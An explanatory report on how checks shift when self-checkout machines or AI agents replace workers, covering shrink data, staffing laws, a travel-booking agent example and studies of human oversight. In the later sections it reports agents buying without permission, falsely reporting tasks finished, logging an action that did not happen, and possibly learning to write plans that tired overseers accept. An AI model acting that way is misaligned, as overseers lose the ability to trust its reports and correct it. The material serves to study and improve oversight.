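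The Shift Project recruits people through Facebook and Instagram ads, so its respondents may not be typical, although weighting the answers to resemble the wider workforce didn't change the results. A better test would follow the same shops before and after they installed the machines, and compare them with similar shops that didn't. Eom and Schneider conclude that self-checkout "often leads to understaffed workplaces", but their comparison can't support a claim that strong.

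Judging by their figures on bullying, staffing may matter more than the machines. In workplaces that were always understaffed, 25% of workers said customers bullied them often or always, compared with 11% elsewhere. Workers with self-checkout were only 12% more likely to report bullying than workers without it. These are associations too, and a worker who has had a bad week with customers may be more likely to call the shop understaffed.

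### Dollar General takes out its machines

Dollar General, an American discount chain that mostly serves small towns, expanded self-checkout and then cut it back within two years. In June 2022 it announced a trial of 200 shops with only self-checkout, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Dollar General Voids Self-Checkout at 12,000 Stores, Citing Shrink* (2024). By early 2024 more than 14,000 of its shops had self-checkout machines.

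Dollar General changed course in March 2024. Supermarket News reported that the company would remove self-checkout from the roughly 300 stores with the highest shrink, have employees assist customers at checkout in about 9,000 others, and limit the machines to five items in the rest. The chief executive, Todd Vasos, told investors that customers wanted more "personal engagement" and that the changes could materially reduce shrink (Fortune, 2024).

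Dollar General converted another 3,000 stores in May, bringing the total to about 12,000. Grocery Dive says the chain had "removed or limited" self-checkout in these stores, so some may have kept a machine. According to Chain Store Age's *Dollar General to offer self-checkout in ‘limited’ number of stores*, the stores that kept self-checkout were mostly busy ones with low shrink (inventory loss).

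Dollar General's losses were still getting worse as it removed the machines. In the first quarter of the 2024 financial year, shrink was 59 basis points higher than a year earlier (MarketBeat, *Dollar General Q1 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2024). (MarketBeat numbers the company's financial years one ahead.) By the fourth quarter it was 68 basis points lower than a year earlier (Fortune, 2025), and it kept falling through 2025. The year-on-year improvement was 61 basis points in the first quarter (Dollar General, *DG Q1 2025 Earnings Call*) and 108 in the second, worth about $116 million on sales of $10.7 billion (Dollar General, *DG Q2 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). It was 90 basis points in the third quarter (MarketBeat, *Dollar General Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025) and about 80 in the fourth (MarketBeat, *Dollar General Q4 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

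The rise in shrink in early 2024 isn't evidence against removing the machines. Kelly Dilts, then the finance chief, told investors that any action takes a full year to show up properly in the accounts. The first improvement of 2025 did little more than reverse that rise. Shrink had risen by 59 basis points and then fell by 61, which left it almost exactly where it had been in the first quarter of 2023. The later falls are stronger evidence of improvement.

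Shrink also fell in shops that had never had self-checkout, so removing the machines may not explain all of the improvement. On the June 2025 call, Dilts said that shops without self-checkout were seeing "similar levels of improvement" to those that had removed it. In August she repeated that shrink was improving in shops that had never had the machines, but still called the removal "a big tailwind". Singh (2026), in *Dollar General's Shrink Reduction Is Now the Key Margin Tailwind*, puts the number of shops that never had them at roughly 6,500 and attributes the figure to management. That is plausible for a chain of nearly 21,000 shops, of which a little over 14,000 once had machines.

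Those shops are a rough comparison group. They went through the chain's other changes but had no machines to remove, so their improvement suggests how much the other shops might have improved anyway. If both groups improved by 61 basis points, removing the machines had no measurable effect. But two "similar" improvements could still differ enough to reflect a real effect. If converted shops made 60% of the chain's sales and improved by 70 basis points while the rest improved by 48, the average would still be about 61, and the removal could explain the 22-point difference. The company gave no figures for either group.

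The one-basis-point rule also suggests that removing the machines can't explain the whole fall in shrink. The chain converted about 12,000 of roughly 20,000 shops. Assuming all the shops were equally busy, the rule would predict a saving of only 60 basis points across the chain, even if every sale in the converted shops had gone through a machine. Shrink fell by 108 basis points in the second quarter of 2025. The rule is rough and comes mainly from supermarkets, but losses at the machines would have had to be far higher than it predicts to account for the whole fall.

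Many other changes could explain the improvement. On Dollar General's *DG Q1 2024 Earnings Call*, Vasos described holding less stock, improving deliveries and taking frequently lost products out of high-shrink shops. Dilts later added lower staff turnover and larger bonuses for reducing shrink. Staffing may have helped too, since Vasos said the company had invested in both hours and wages in its shops over the past couple of years. One untested possibility is that both kinds of shop improved because more of each had somebody at the front, and removing the machines may have been one way to put a person there.

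The comparison has other weaknesses. The chain removed machines from its worst shops first, and some of those would probably have improved anyway, which makes removal look more effective than it was. But the shops that never had machines may have gained more from the other measures, which would make removal look less effective. With 14,000 shops to choose from, the chain could have avoided much of this uncertainty by removing the machines from a random half and waiting a year before doing the rest, though if removal worked, the second half would have had another year of losses. Retail Dive notes that the National Retail Federation has stopped publishing its shrink report, so outsiders also now have less to compare the results with.

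Shoppers may still have to do some of the checking after a store brings back cashiers. *Could more store associates solve Dollar General's FTC woes?* (James, 2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission is suing Dollar General over alleged pricing discrepancies. If the allegations are right, customers have had reason to check their bills even when an employee did the scanning. In December 2026, Vasos declined to discuss the lawsuit but said he was happy with the company's spending on store labour.

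### Other retailers cut back while self-checkout grew

Walmart, Target and Safeway have also scaled back self-checkout, and the British grocer Booths has ended most of its self-checkout. Moradi and colleagues found that Target, Walmart and Dollar General had often cited theft and other losses as reasons for cutting back, while Eom and Schneider report that retailers gave customer satisfaction as their main reason. Both may be true, but retailers have a reason to prefer the explanation that doesn't cast suspicion on their customers.

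Self-checkout is still very common. It handled 54% of transactions at the retailers in Hopkins's 2026 study, although one industry measure that Moradi and colleagues cite puts its share of American grocery transactions at 29%. In 2022 ECR Retail Loss found that retailers were mostly adding systems and that self-checkout was spreading to clothing shops. Press coverage can give the opposite impression because a famous chain removing its machines is more newsworthy than a supermarket adding a few.

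Many of the cutbacks limit who can use the machines. An item limit like Dollar General's restricts self-checkout to small baskets, which are less likely to contain a mistake. It also sends more large baskets to the staffed lanes, where cashiers already complain about them.

### Laws that fix the number of attendants

Some American cities now set a minimum number of attendants by law. Long Beach, California, adopted an ordinance in August 2025 that covers larger grocery and drug stores and took effect that September. According to CalChamber's *Long Beach Adopts Self-Checkout Staffing Ordinance* (2025), a store must have at least one employee for every three self-checkout stations. That employee must monitor the stations continuously and can't have other tasks that interfere. The store must also keep a staffed lane open, post signs explaining the rules, and prohibit alcohol, tobacco and goods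 with anti-theft devices at self-checkout. LAist adds that customers can bring no more than 15 items.

Penalties start at $100 per employee per day and rise by $100 each day until the store complies, up to $1,000 per day, according to California Employment Law Report (2025). A store that ignored the rule for ten days would owe $5,500 per employee.

Supporters of Long Beach's ordinance argued that self-checkout increased theft, made shops less safe for staff and customers, and strained the police, according to the City of Long Beach's *Grocery Store and Retail Drug Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow Up* (2025). UFCW Local 324, a union that backed the ordinance, presents it as a way to protect jobs and improve service. California Employment Law Report, a blog for employers, objects that the city is "effectively regulating automation out of existence". Both have a stake in the ordinance,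 since the union's members would get more hours and employers would have to pay for them.

The objection seems too strong for a busy shop. In the earlier example, a cashier needs two minutes for a basket and a shopper needs four. The cashier serves 30 customers an hour, and three machines in constant use serve 45, so the shop still serves 50% more customers per hour of paid work. The saving shrinks or disappears when trade is slow. Late in the evening, a shop that could manage with one person at a till would need a second person to open even one machine, so it would probably switch all the machines off.

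A stricter ratio would change the result even at busy times. California State Assembly describes a state bill that would require one employee for every two open machines. On the same figures, two machines serve 30 customers an hour, the same as one cashier, so the shop would save no labour and still have to buy the machines. The bill's author says that self-checkout causes 16 times as much shrink as a cashier. We can't estimate the money lost without knowing the cashier's own loss rate, because 16 times 0.03% of sales is about 0.5%, while 16 times 0.2% is more than 3%.

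Long Beach's ratio is within the range that attendants prefer. In a survey by ECR Retail Loss, 53% thought they could manage one to four machines effectively, and another 31% said five or six. But having fewer machines won't be enough for every attendant, since about half of those with four or fewer struggled at least some of the time. The study recommends that retailers also consider how many customers a shop has, when they come, how often alerts occur and how much crime there is. A fixed ratio is easier for an inspector to check, but it requires the same staffing per machine in a quiet pharmacy as in a supermarket on a Saturday.

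The ban on certain goods may help attendants as much as the ratio does. Age checks and security tags were the two most frequent interruptions in the survey, and the ordinance sends products with either to the staffed lanes, which should give attendants more time to watch the machines. Cashiers take on that work, along with every trolley of more than 15 items, but the law requires only one staffed lane.

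Proposals to restrict self-checkout are spreading. A proposed 2020 ballot measure in Oregon would have limited grocery stores to two self-checkout machines, but it never reached voters, according to the employment law firm Littler. More recently, Costa Mesa and Santa Ana in California and Providence in Rhode Island have taken up staffing requirements for self-checkout.

There is little evidence yet of how shops have responded or whether the rules work. LAist pictured a sign announcing changes to self-checkout at a Ralphs supermarket in Long Beach, but nobody appears to have published measurements of theft, queues or staffing from before and after the city's ordinance. Costa Mesa's rule took effect in April 2026, and its council will review the results in 2027, according to the city's *Self-Checkout Ordinance* (2026). To learn much from the review, the council will need figures from before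 the rule began and from similar shops in a city without one. Otherwise, it could credit the extra attendants with a drop in theft that happened everywhere that year.

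## Listing the checks and tracing who does them

Shops had used self-checkout for about two decades before researchers measured at all well what had happened to the cashier's checks. A company considering an AI agent can list the checks in the existing job before it replaces the person who does them:

1. Write down everything the worker can change, such as a booking, a payment or a customer's address. Merely looking something up needs less checking and can wait.
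2. For each kind of change, write down every check the worker makes before, during and after it, including any that nobody assigned.
3. Mark each check as performed by the agent, dropped or passed on.
4. Write down who does it now, and when. The entry should be a job title or a name, because nobody can phone "the business" to ask whether it checked.

The assessor can start with the written procedure, then look for unassigned checks by sitting beside several workers for a day or two and asking which mistake they last corrected and how they noticed it. Records of corrected mistakes also help, because somebody must have caught each one.

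### A clerk who changes bookings

Suppose a travel company employs clerks who change customers' flights over the phone, and it wants to give the job to an AI agent that customers reach by chat. The agent can read bookings, search for flights, make changes, and charge or refund a card.

The rules can come from *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test in which language models act as customer-service agents for an imaginary airline, shop and phone company. The airline's agent must get the customer's user ID, find the booking and apply the fare rules. Before changing anything, it must list the details and wait for an explicit "yes". Everyone on a booking must take the same flights.

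| Check | What the clerk did | With the agent | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Asked for a name, date of birth and booking reference | Performed, less thoroughly | Agent, which asks for a user ID |
| New dates | Read them back and queried odd ones | Passed on | Customer, who reads a summary before saying yes |
| Fare rules | Looked them up and asked a supervisor about unclear cases | Performed | Agent |
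| Fellow travellers | Asked whether everyone on the booking had agreed | Dropped | Nobody before the change; the fellow traveller afterwards |
| Refund or extra charge | Worked out the sum and explained it | Sum performed, verification passed on | Agent, then the customer, from a card statement |
| Customer's understanding | Heard hesitation and explained again | Passed on | Customer |
| Rest of the trip | Noticed a hotel night that no longer fitted | Dropped | Nobody, until the customer arrives at the hotel |

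Marking the identity check "performed" may need a qualification, because the airline's agent needs only the user ID. Anyone who has seen Anna's ID on a printed itinerary could pass as Anna. In the same test, the phone company's agent can look customers up by name only if they also give a date of birth.

It also matters which machine performs a check. Booking software that blocks forbidden changes will do so every time, while a rule that appears only in the agent's instructions works only when the agent reads and applies it correctly. According to the airline's instructions, the booking software does not check whether the rules permit a change, so the agent is the only safeguard.

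Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited the test's written rules for the airline and the shop and found gaps in both. The shop's gaps affected none of its 114 tasks because the software blocked further changes once an agent had modified an order. The airline's gaps affected seven of its 50 tasks. The airline's rules were also more complicated, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to the software. Still, an assessor should write "booking software" or "agent" in the last column, since "the system" could mean either.

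### One wrong change, followed through

The table shows who does each check, but not what happens when one fails. For that, Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, suggest following a single action through seven stages:

- Permission: who authorised the action, and how far that authority goes.
- Action: the step that changes something.
- Trace: the record that the action leaves.
- Checkpoint: a pause at which somebody can still stop it.
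- Validation: a check of the result that is sufficiently independent of the agent.
- Recovery: undoing the change, or making up for it.
- Contestation: a way for the people it affects to challenge it and get a review.

Suppose Anna has booked return flights for herself and her friend Ben. She asks the agent to move "my flight home" from Sunday to Monday. Because everyone on a booking must take the same flights, the agent prepares to move them both. It sends her a summary in which the return flight changes to Monday for an extra £80. Anna assumes the £80 is for her own ticket and says yes. A clerk would probably have asked whether Ben was staying on too, and explained that Anna couldn't move her ticket alone.

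Anna gave permission to change one ticket, but her account gave the agent access to both. The agent moved two seats with a single instruction to the booking software. It left a good trace, since the log contains her request, the summary, her answer and the change. The checkpoint came at the right time, before the agent changed anything, but the summary didn't name the travellers or break down the charge, so Anna had little chance of spotting the mistake.

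Nothing validated the change. A second AI model that read only the agent's summary would have found no error, because both seats did move to Monday and the charge was £80. It would have needed Anna's original message and the passenger list to catch the mistake. Anna finds out that evening, when a confirmation email arrives with two names on it. Recovery depends on whether Sunday's flight still has seats. If it is full, the company can only compensate her. She can contest the change because she has an account and a booking reference, but the log will show that she agreed to it.

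Ben never gave permission, and Anna probably couldn't give it for him. As Shi and DiFranzo point out, access to a customer's account doesn't bring authority over every traveller on it. A trace exists, but Ben can't see it and may not know that an agent was involved. Nobody offered him a checkpoint. He validates the change himself on Sunday morning, when he tries to check in and can't, and he has to work a shift on Monday.

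He can't ask the agent for his old seat back, because he has no user ID. If he complains, he has to contact a company he has never dealt with and describe a change he never saw. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving people in his position a reference number for the action, the name of the organisation responsible and a way to challenge the action without an account.

A clearer summary would probably have prevented this mistake. But it wouldn't have protected Ben if Anna had understood that his seat would move and agreed anyway. A company that traced the change only from Anna's side would improve the summary and think it had solved the problem.

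### What developers publish about the stages

An assessor will probably try to fill in these stages from the developer's documents. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents on AI systems that take actions and on how to govern them. They comprised 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. The table shows how many of the 63 made each function visible:

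| Function | Clearly visible | Partly visible | Unclear or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Traces | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Checkpoint placement | 6 | 40 | 16 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 22 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 22 |
| Contestation | 1 | 28 | 34 |

(Three rows add up to 62 because the function didn't apply to one document.)

The only clear case of contestation was in a general framework for designing AI that people can challenge. No document about a working agent clearly described how someone like Ben could get a review. Thirty documents clearly showed effects on third parties, so writing about agents often mentions bystanders but rarely describes what they can do.

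These figures show what organisations and researchers publish, and a company may have good controls that it doesn't describe in public. Most of the documents are research papers, and someone writing about how well an agent edits code has little reason to explain a complaints process. The 17 other sources showed the same pattern, with tool use clear in 11 and recovery in none, but that is a small group. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that described in some detail how agents work, so the sample isn't representative. Only one person did the main coding.

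The contrast also depends on a strict definition of "clearly visible". If partly visible functions count too, checkpoints appear in 46 of the 63 documents and recovery in 40. Most of the documents mention these controls but leave out the details a reader would need to judge them.

The coding rules help an assessor tell a real answer from a vague one. Saying that a human is "in the loop" counted as only partial unless it was clear when the person steps in and for which actions. Rerunning the same model didn't automatically count as independent validation. Retrying a failed task didn't count as recovery, and a feedback form didn't fully count as contestation unless somebody had to review the submissions. If the travel company's developer answers "human oversight" when asked who checks refunds, the assessor should leave that row blank and ask again.

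Shi and DiFranzo haven't tested whether agents that cover all seven stages cause less harm. The stages help identify missing controls, but a company could address all seven poorly.

### Reviewers out of sight

Sometimes a check passes to people whom neither the customer nor the deployer can see. Amazon's workers in India double-checked some transactions from its till-free Just Walk Out shops and labelled footage, as The Information first reported in May 2023. A visitor listing the checks would naturally have written "cameras" beside "noticing every item". According to the reporter, quoted by Retail Insight Network, the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in May 2022, at least 14 times Amazon's internal target of 20 to 50.

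The story attracted little attention until April 2024, when Amazon announced it was removing the system from its larger American grocery shops. Some articles then claimed that people in India had been watching shoppers live. Amazon (2024) called reports that the system relied on remote reviewers "erroneous" and said its staff "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts".

That denial is compatible with a good deal of human checking. An Amazon spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *Amazon’s ‘Just Walk Out’ Pivot* that staff "validate a small portion of shopping visits" using recorded clips. Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, told Del Rey (2024) in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech* that the system "can't audit itself". For that reason, he said, people review a small share of visits before the shopper gets a receipt, particularly when the system has low confidence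 about who took what. He wouldn't say how large that share was.

Amazon and The Information agree that people checked some of the transactions, but disagree about how many and why. Kumar thought 700 sounded high, and said that Amazon had labelled many early visits afterwards to train the system, without delaying receipts. The 700 figure counts reviews, and a single sale may have needed more than one, so it doesn't follow that people checked 70% of sales. Kumar told GeekWire that human involvement had fallen as the system became more accurate, but he gave no number.

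Amazon has since decided to close its own Go and Fresh shops, but Just Walk Out still operates in more than 360 places run by other companies. A stadium operator that installs it knows what its own staff do, but may not know how often Amazon's reviewers step in.

The travel company would be in the same position if the agent's developer had people approving doubtful changes. The company should ask the developer what share of changes these people review, what sends a change to them and what happens when they are busy. Otherwise, the agent could do well in a three-month trial because of reviewers the developer later removes to save money.

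### Mistakes in making the list

A list of checks copied from the official procedure is quick to make, but it leaves out what workers do when the procedure doesn't settle a case. Under the airline rules in *τ²-Bench*, customers with the cheapest ticket, called basic economy, can't change their flights but can pay for a better cabin. The rules are unclear on whether a customer who upgrades can then change flights. A clerk could ask a supervisor, or might know what the office usually does.

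Cao ran three AI models through the test four times each. In one task of this kind, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Mistral's model treated the upgrade as a way to change the flight, while Moonshot's Kimi treated the original restriction as still in force. The people who maintain the test have not settled the matter either. In a later revision, they allowed the two-step route in one task and refused it in another.

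Cao found 15 such gaps in the airline's rules. The models succeeded in 37% of runs in the seven tasks the gaps affected, compared with 51% in the other tasks. Success meant matching the one answer that the test's makers had chosen, so some of the failures were reasonable readings of the rules. Others had nothing to do with the rules. In two tasks about delay compensation, seven of Kimi's eight runs ended early because of technical errors or missing data. The 14-point difference therefore doesn't measure how many bad decisions the gaps caused. The audit is better evidence that a procedure can seem complete while depending on the judgement of the people who follow it.

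An assessor can find many of these gaps without running the agent, since Cao identified all of them from the text of the rules. Cao asked whether each rule covers the situation, handles borderline cases and combines clearly with the other rules, and whether it relies on something unstated. The fare-rules row in the travel company's table should be two rows, one for applying a clear rule and one for recognising an unclear one. The agent applies the clear rules, but perhaps nobody now checks for unclear ones.

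Another mistake is to leave out things that workers notice by accident. No procedure told the clerk to ask about Ben or the hotel. She asked because she could see the whole trip on her screen. She is more likely to mention this if someone asks about the last few mistakes she caught than if they ask what her job involves.

The opposite mistake is to credit the clerk with checks she seldom made. If clerks asked about fellow travellers in only 10 of 200 recorded calls, Ben was hardly safer before the agent. The company may still want to add the check, but it shouldn't count its absence as a loss caused by automation.

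The easiest mistake is to write "the user" beside every check the agent can't do. In the travel company's table, Anna's single "yes" is supposed to confirm the dates and show that she understands the change. Many companies would also treat it as agreement to the charge and as Ben's consent. Shi and DiFranzo call this "displaced verification labor", where someone has to judge a result but the evidence is in records they can't reach or in a summary that leaves too much out.

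An entry that names the user should therefore also state what she sees, when she sees it and what she can do if it looks wrong. For the new dates, Anna sees the day of the flight before the change is made and can say no. She sees nothing about Ben, so the entry for his consent should be "nobody". The company would have to test whether Anna would spot a wrong date in practice.

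## Testing whether users can do the checking

Before relying on Anna to confirm her own flight changes, the travel company needs to know what the agent will ask her to do and how often people manage to do it.

### What developers ask of users

Developers pass error-checking to users mainly through approval prompts, instructions to watch the agent, warnings to double-check its work, and activity logs to read afterwards.

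An approval prompt is an agent's request for permission to take an action. For actions that ChatGPT takes through connected apps, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* advises users to "Review the app, account, and proposed action before approving a request." The user can allow only that action or later low-risk ones as well. Some personal accounts offer "Always allow", which ends the prompts for supported actions.

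Google's browser agent can book travel and fill shopping carts. In *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Google tells users that "Monitoring your tasks is the most important way to protect against risk". But on a marketing page, *Help right where you need it*, it invites them to "Sit back and put Gemini on auto browse". It is hard to do both, because much of the time the agent saves comes from letting the user look away.

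Google also warns on the help page that the agent "can make mistakes and do unexpected things", including buying something without permission and reporting that a task is finished when it isn't. Users won't catch the purchase if they rely on permission prompts, or the false report if they read only the final message.

As for logs, OpenAI's *Scale your team with workspace agents* tells organisations that they can "review logs to understand what agents did".

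In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace prompts with an automatic reviewer as the default in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Anthropic's documentation says that "A separate classifier model reviews actions instead of you", though it still advises users to "Review suggested commands before approval" when working with untrusted content. OpenAI has a similar option, and OpenAI's *Permission modes* warns that it "can make mistakes".

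### Why each method can fail

Approval prompts fail mainly because users see so many of them. Most of what an agent proposes is harmless, so a user who reads 50 prompts and approves them all gains nothing from reading them. After a while she may click without looking, which Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* calls "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users have avoided prompts by either bypassing permission checks or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.

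Watching an agent fails as a check when the user loses track of what it is doing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how people become passive once a system seldom needs them, even though they must still be alert enough to step in. Someone who looks up after ten minutes sees the page the agent has reached but not the mistake it made on the way there.

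A warning to double-check doesn't show users where the mistake is, and automation bias makes it easy to accept the output. People are also more likely to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own. Anna saw a charge of £80 and quickly thought of a reason for it.

Logs can be too long to read and too technical to judge. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) cites a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US presidential birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. Reading it at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, probably longer than looking up the answer. The reader would also need the expertise to recognise a bad step.

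### The irony of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described these problems in industrial plants where machines had taken over most of the operators' work. Designers automated what they could and left people with the rest, which included watching the machine and taking over when it failed. The more the machine did by itself, the less practice operators got at running the plant by hand. This left them less prepared to take over, yet they had to do so in the most difficult situations.

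The same could happen to a clerk who spends all day approving an AI agent's flight changes. She would rarely look up a fare rule, and after a year she might be slow to notice that the agent had applied one wrongly.

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "Oversight degrades the overseer." They say people who supervise agents for long periods get tired, practise less and think less critically, so their approvals are less reliable. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people accept, which would make the next round of checking worse.

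Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and much of the evidence they cite comes from people using AI for other work, such as performing colonoscopies or writing essays. That evidence supports the idea that unused skills fade, but it is weaker evidence that supervising an agent makes a person worse at supervising. Some people may also improve as they learn where an agent goes wrong, much as people learned when to trust a search engine. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people can take their time judging search results, while an agent's user has to authorise actions as the work goes on. Learning also requires the agent to fail in predictable ways, which current agents often don't.

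### Three studies of people checking an agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and writes code. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

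In the first study, participants used the agent for three tasks at once: putting a pizza in an online cart, listing a website's tuna appetiser recipes, and working out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or break down, the person and the agent together got the pizza wrong in 1 of 9, the recipes in 5 of 10, and the aquarium in 10 of 12. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

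The failed pizza order shows a weakness of logs. The agent logged that it had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Because the agent writes the log itself, even a careful reader can be misled.

The second study tested three ways of displaying a finished task. Participants saw the agent's answer and had to judge whether it was correct:

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
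|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Written summary linked to evidence | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who missed an error often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this, because it shows a sensible series of steps without showing that the agent carried out each one properly. But each display came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the list's errors may have been easier to spot. The gap between 39% and 65% is only six judgements out of 23.

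The third study was better controlled. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with Magentic-UI's ordinary display and four with a new one. The researchers balanced which tasks went with which display. The new display added a checklist of requirements, a list of the agent's assumptions and links to the evidence for each. Half of the answers were wrong.

Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants caught no more errors, missing 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole gain came from accepting more of the right answers, two of which participants had rejected with the ordinary display.

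Participants who caught an error took less time with the new display, averaging 230 seconds instead of 271. But participants who missed an error were more confident that they were right when they used the new display, rating their confidence at 4.82 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.64 for the old one. One possible reason is that the researchers ticked off a requirement whenever the agent's log recorded it as met, so a wrong answer could come with a column of green ticks. The rise in confidence is based on 11 judgements per display, and its true size could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

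Participants in this study knew their job was to judge the answers, had about five minutes for each, and could repeat the task themselves in a browser. They still missed nearly half the errors. People using an agent to save time would probably miss more, though they might know their own plans better than participants knew those of an invented family.

### Four conditions for oversight

Someone who checks only the final answer can miss a faulty method. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory testing how well coding agents do ordinary lab work. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies.

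That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the result fell within the range the lab counted as correct. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. With another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

Another task was to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air in each frame of a video. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame. The program still runs and the graph looks plausible, so a user would have to know about the two conventions to suspect an error.

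From this fieldwork and earlier research, Passi and Singh set out four conditions for effective oversight. Anna meets few of them:

| Condition | What the person needs | Anna's flight change |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | To understand the task and how the agent might fail | She doesn't know that everyone on a booking must take the same flights |
| Observation | To see what the agent is doing and make sense of it | The summary leaves out the travellers' names |
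| Control | To set limits on what the agent may do | She can't restrict it to her own seat |
| Intervention | To stop or correct an error in time | She can say no beforehand; afterwards Sunday's flight may be full |

Passi and Singh argue that developers usually focus on intervention and neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a clear account of what the agent has done. Their examples come from one laboratory, and they didn't test whether meeting all four conditions is enough. The conditions are most useful for working out why a check is failing.

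### Why a high approval rate proves little

A deployer will already have some figures on how users respond to the agent. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News adds that this share rises above 40% by a user's 750th session, while interruptions rise from about 5% to 9% of turns. Experienced users may be watching the agent and stepping in instead of approving each step. They may also be giving it harder tasks, which need more correction.

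An approval rate of 97% could mean that the agent is nearly always right or that users rarely read the prompts. Let e be the share of requests that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the user catches (the detection rate), and f the share of correct requests that she refuses by mistake. The approval rate is then:

(1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − d)

Suppose she never refuses a correct request, so f is zero. If 3% of requests are wrong and she catches them all, she approves 97% of requests and no errors get through. If 30% are wrong and she catches one in ten, she also approves 97%, but 27 of every 100 requests are errors that she has approved. Counting more requests won't help the company tell these cases apart, because the approval rate is the same in both.

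### Planting known errors

Measuring the detection rate requires knowing which requests are wrong. Waiting for real errors is slow when the agent is usually right, and a sample may contain too few to give a reliable rate. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of a random sample of 100 items containing two defects, where missing one cuts the detection rate from 100% to 50%. Planting errors solves this, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it. They cite research on airport baggage screening, where software inserts images of banned items into X-ray scans to see whether staff spot them.

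Anthropic ran a test of this kind with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did nothing. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89%. The testers caught only six commands that the reviewer missed, so using both would have raised the total to just under 90%.

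Anthropic published the result to justify making the automatic reviewer the default, and its announcement gives no figure for how often the reviewer blocked safe commands in the experiment. The testers also had little at stake, because the code wasn't theirs. Their detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who get through 50 prompts may be faster and less careful from the start. Testing the same people twice would help separate these explanations.

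The travel company could do that as follows:

1. Take requests that a clerk has confirmed are correct, and plant errors in some of them. Include every kind of mistake that matters, and show the prompt exactly as users will see it.
2. Block the planted changes, so that approving one has no effect.
3. Tell people that tests will happen, but not when or what to look for.
4. Record how many errors they catch, how many correct requests they refuse and how long they spend on each prompt.
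5. Repeat the test after several weeks of normal use, with new errors of the same kinds.

Anna may change a flight once a year, so for customers like her the company can run the first round on a mock website and skip the last step. Office administrators who book their colleagues' travel use the agent every day, and their attention may fade. Suppose ten of them each review 100 requests, five of which contain a planted error. That makes 50 planted errors and 950 correct requests. After eight weeks they do it again:

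| | First test | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date (20 planted) | 19 caught | 18 caught |
| Wrong charge (15 planted) | 12 caught | 8 caught |
| Extra traveller moved (15 planted) | 9 caught | 2 caught |
| All 50 errors | 40 caught (80%) | 28 caught (56%) |
| Correct requests refused, out of 950 | 19 | 10 |
| Typical time per prompt | 20 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Requests approved | 94.1% | 96.2% |

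The administrators' checking got worse while the approval rate went up. They still notice the date but have almost stopped noticing who is travelling, which is the mistake that left Ben without a seat. A manager who saw only the last row might conclude that the agent had improved.

Fifty errors are enough to detect a large change but not to measure it precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89% for the first detection rate and from 42% to 69% for the second. The drop of 24 percentage points could plausibly be as small as six or as large as 42. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater, because the 50 errors come from only ten people and one careless administrator can account for several misses. Giving half the group the two sets of errors in the opposite order would help control for the second set being harder.

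The time users spend on each check helps explain a low detection rate. People who approve a prompt in two seconds probably aren't reading it, so the company might send fewer prompts or schedule breaks. People who study a prompt for a minute and still miss the error more likely lack the knowledge or evidence to find it, so telling them to concentrate won't help.

The overall catch rate also depends on the mix of errors. If 60% of the agent's real mistakes involve an extra traveller, and the other two kinds make up 20% each, the administrators would catch only about 37% of them after eight weeks and miss about 127 out of 200.

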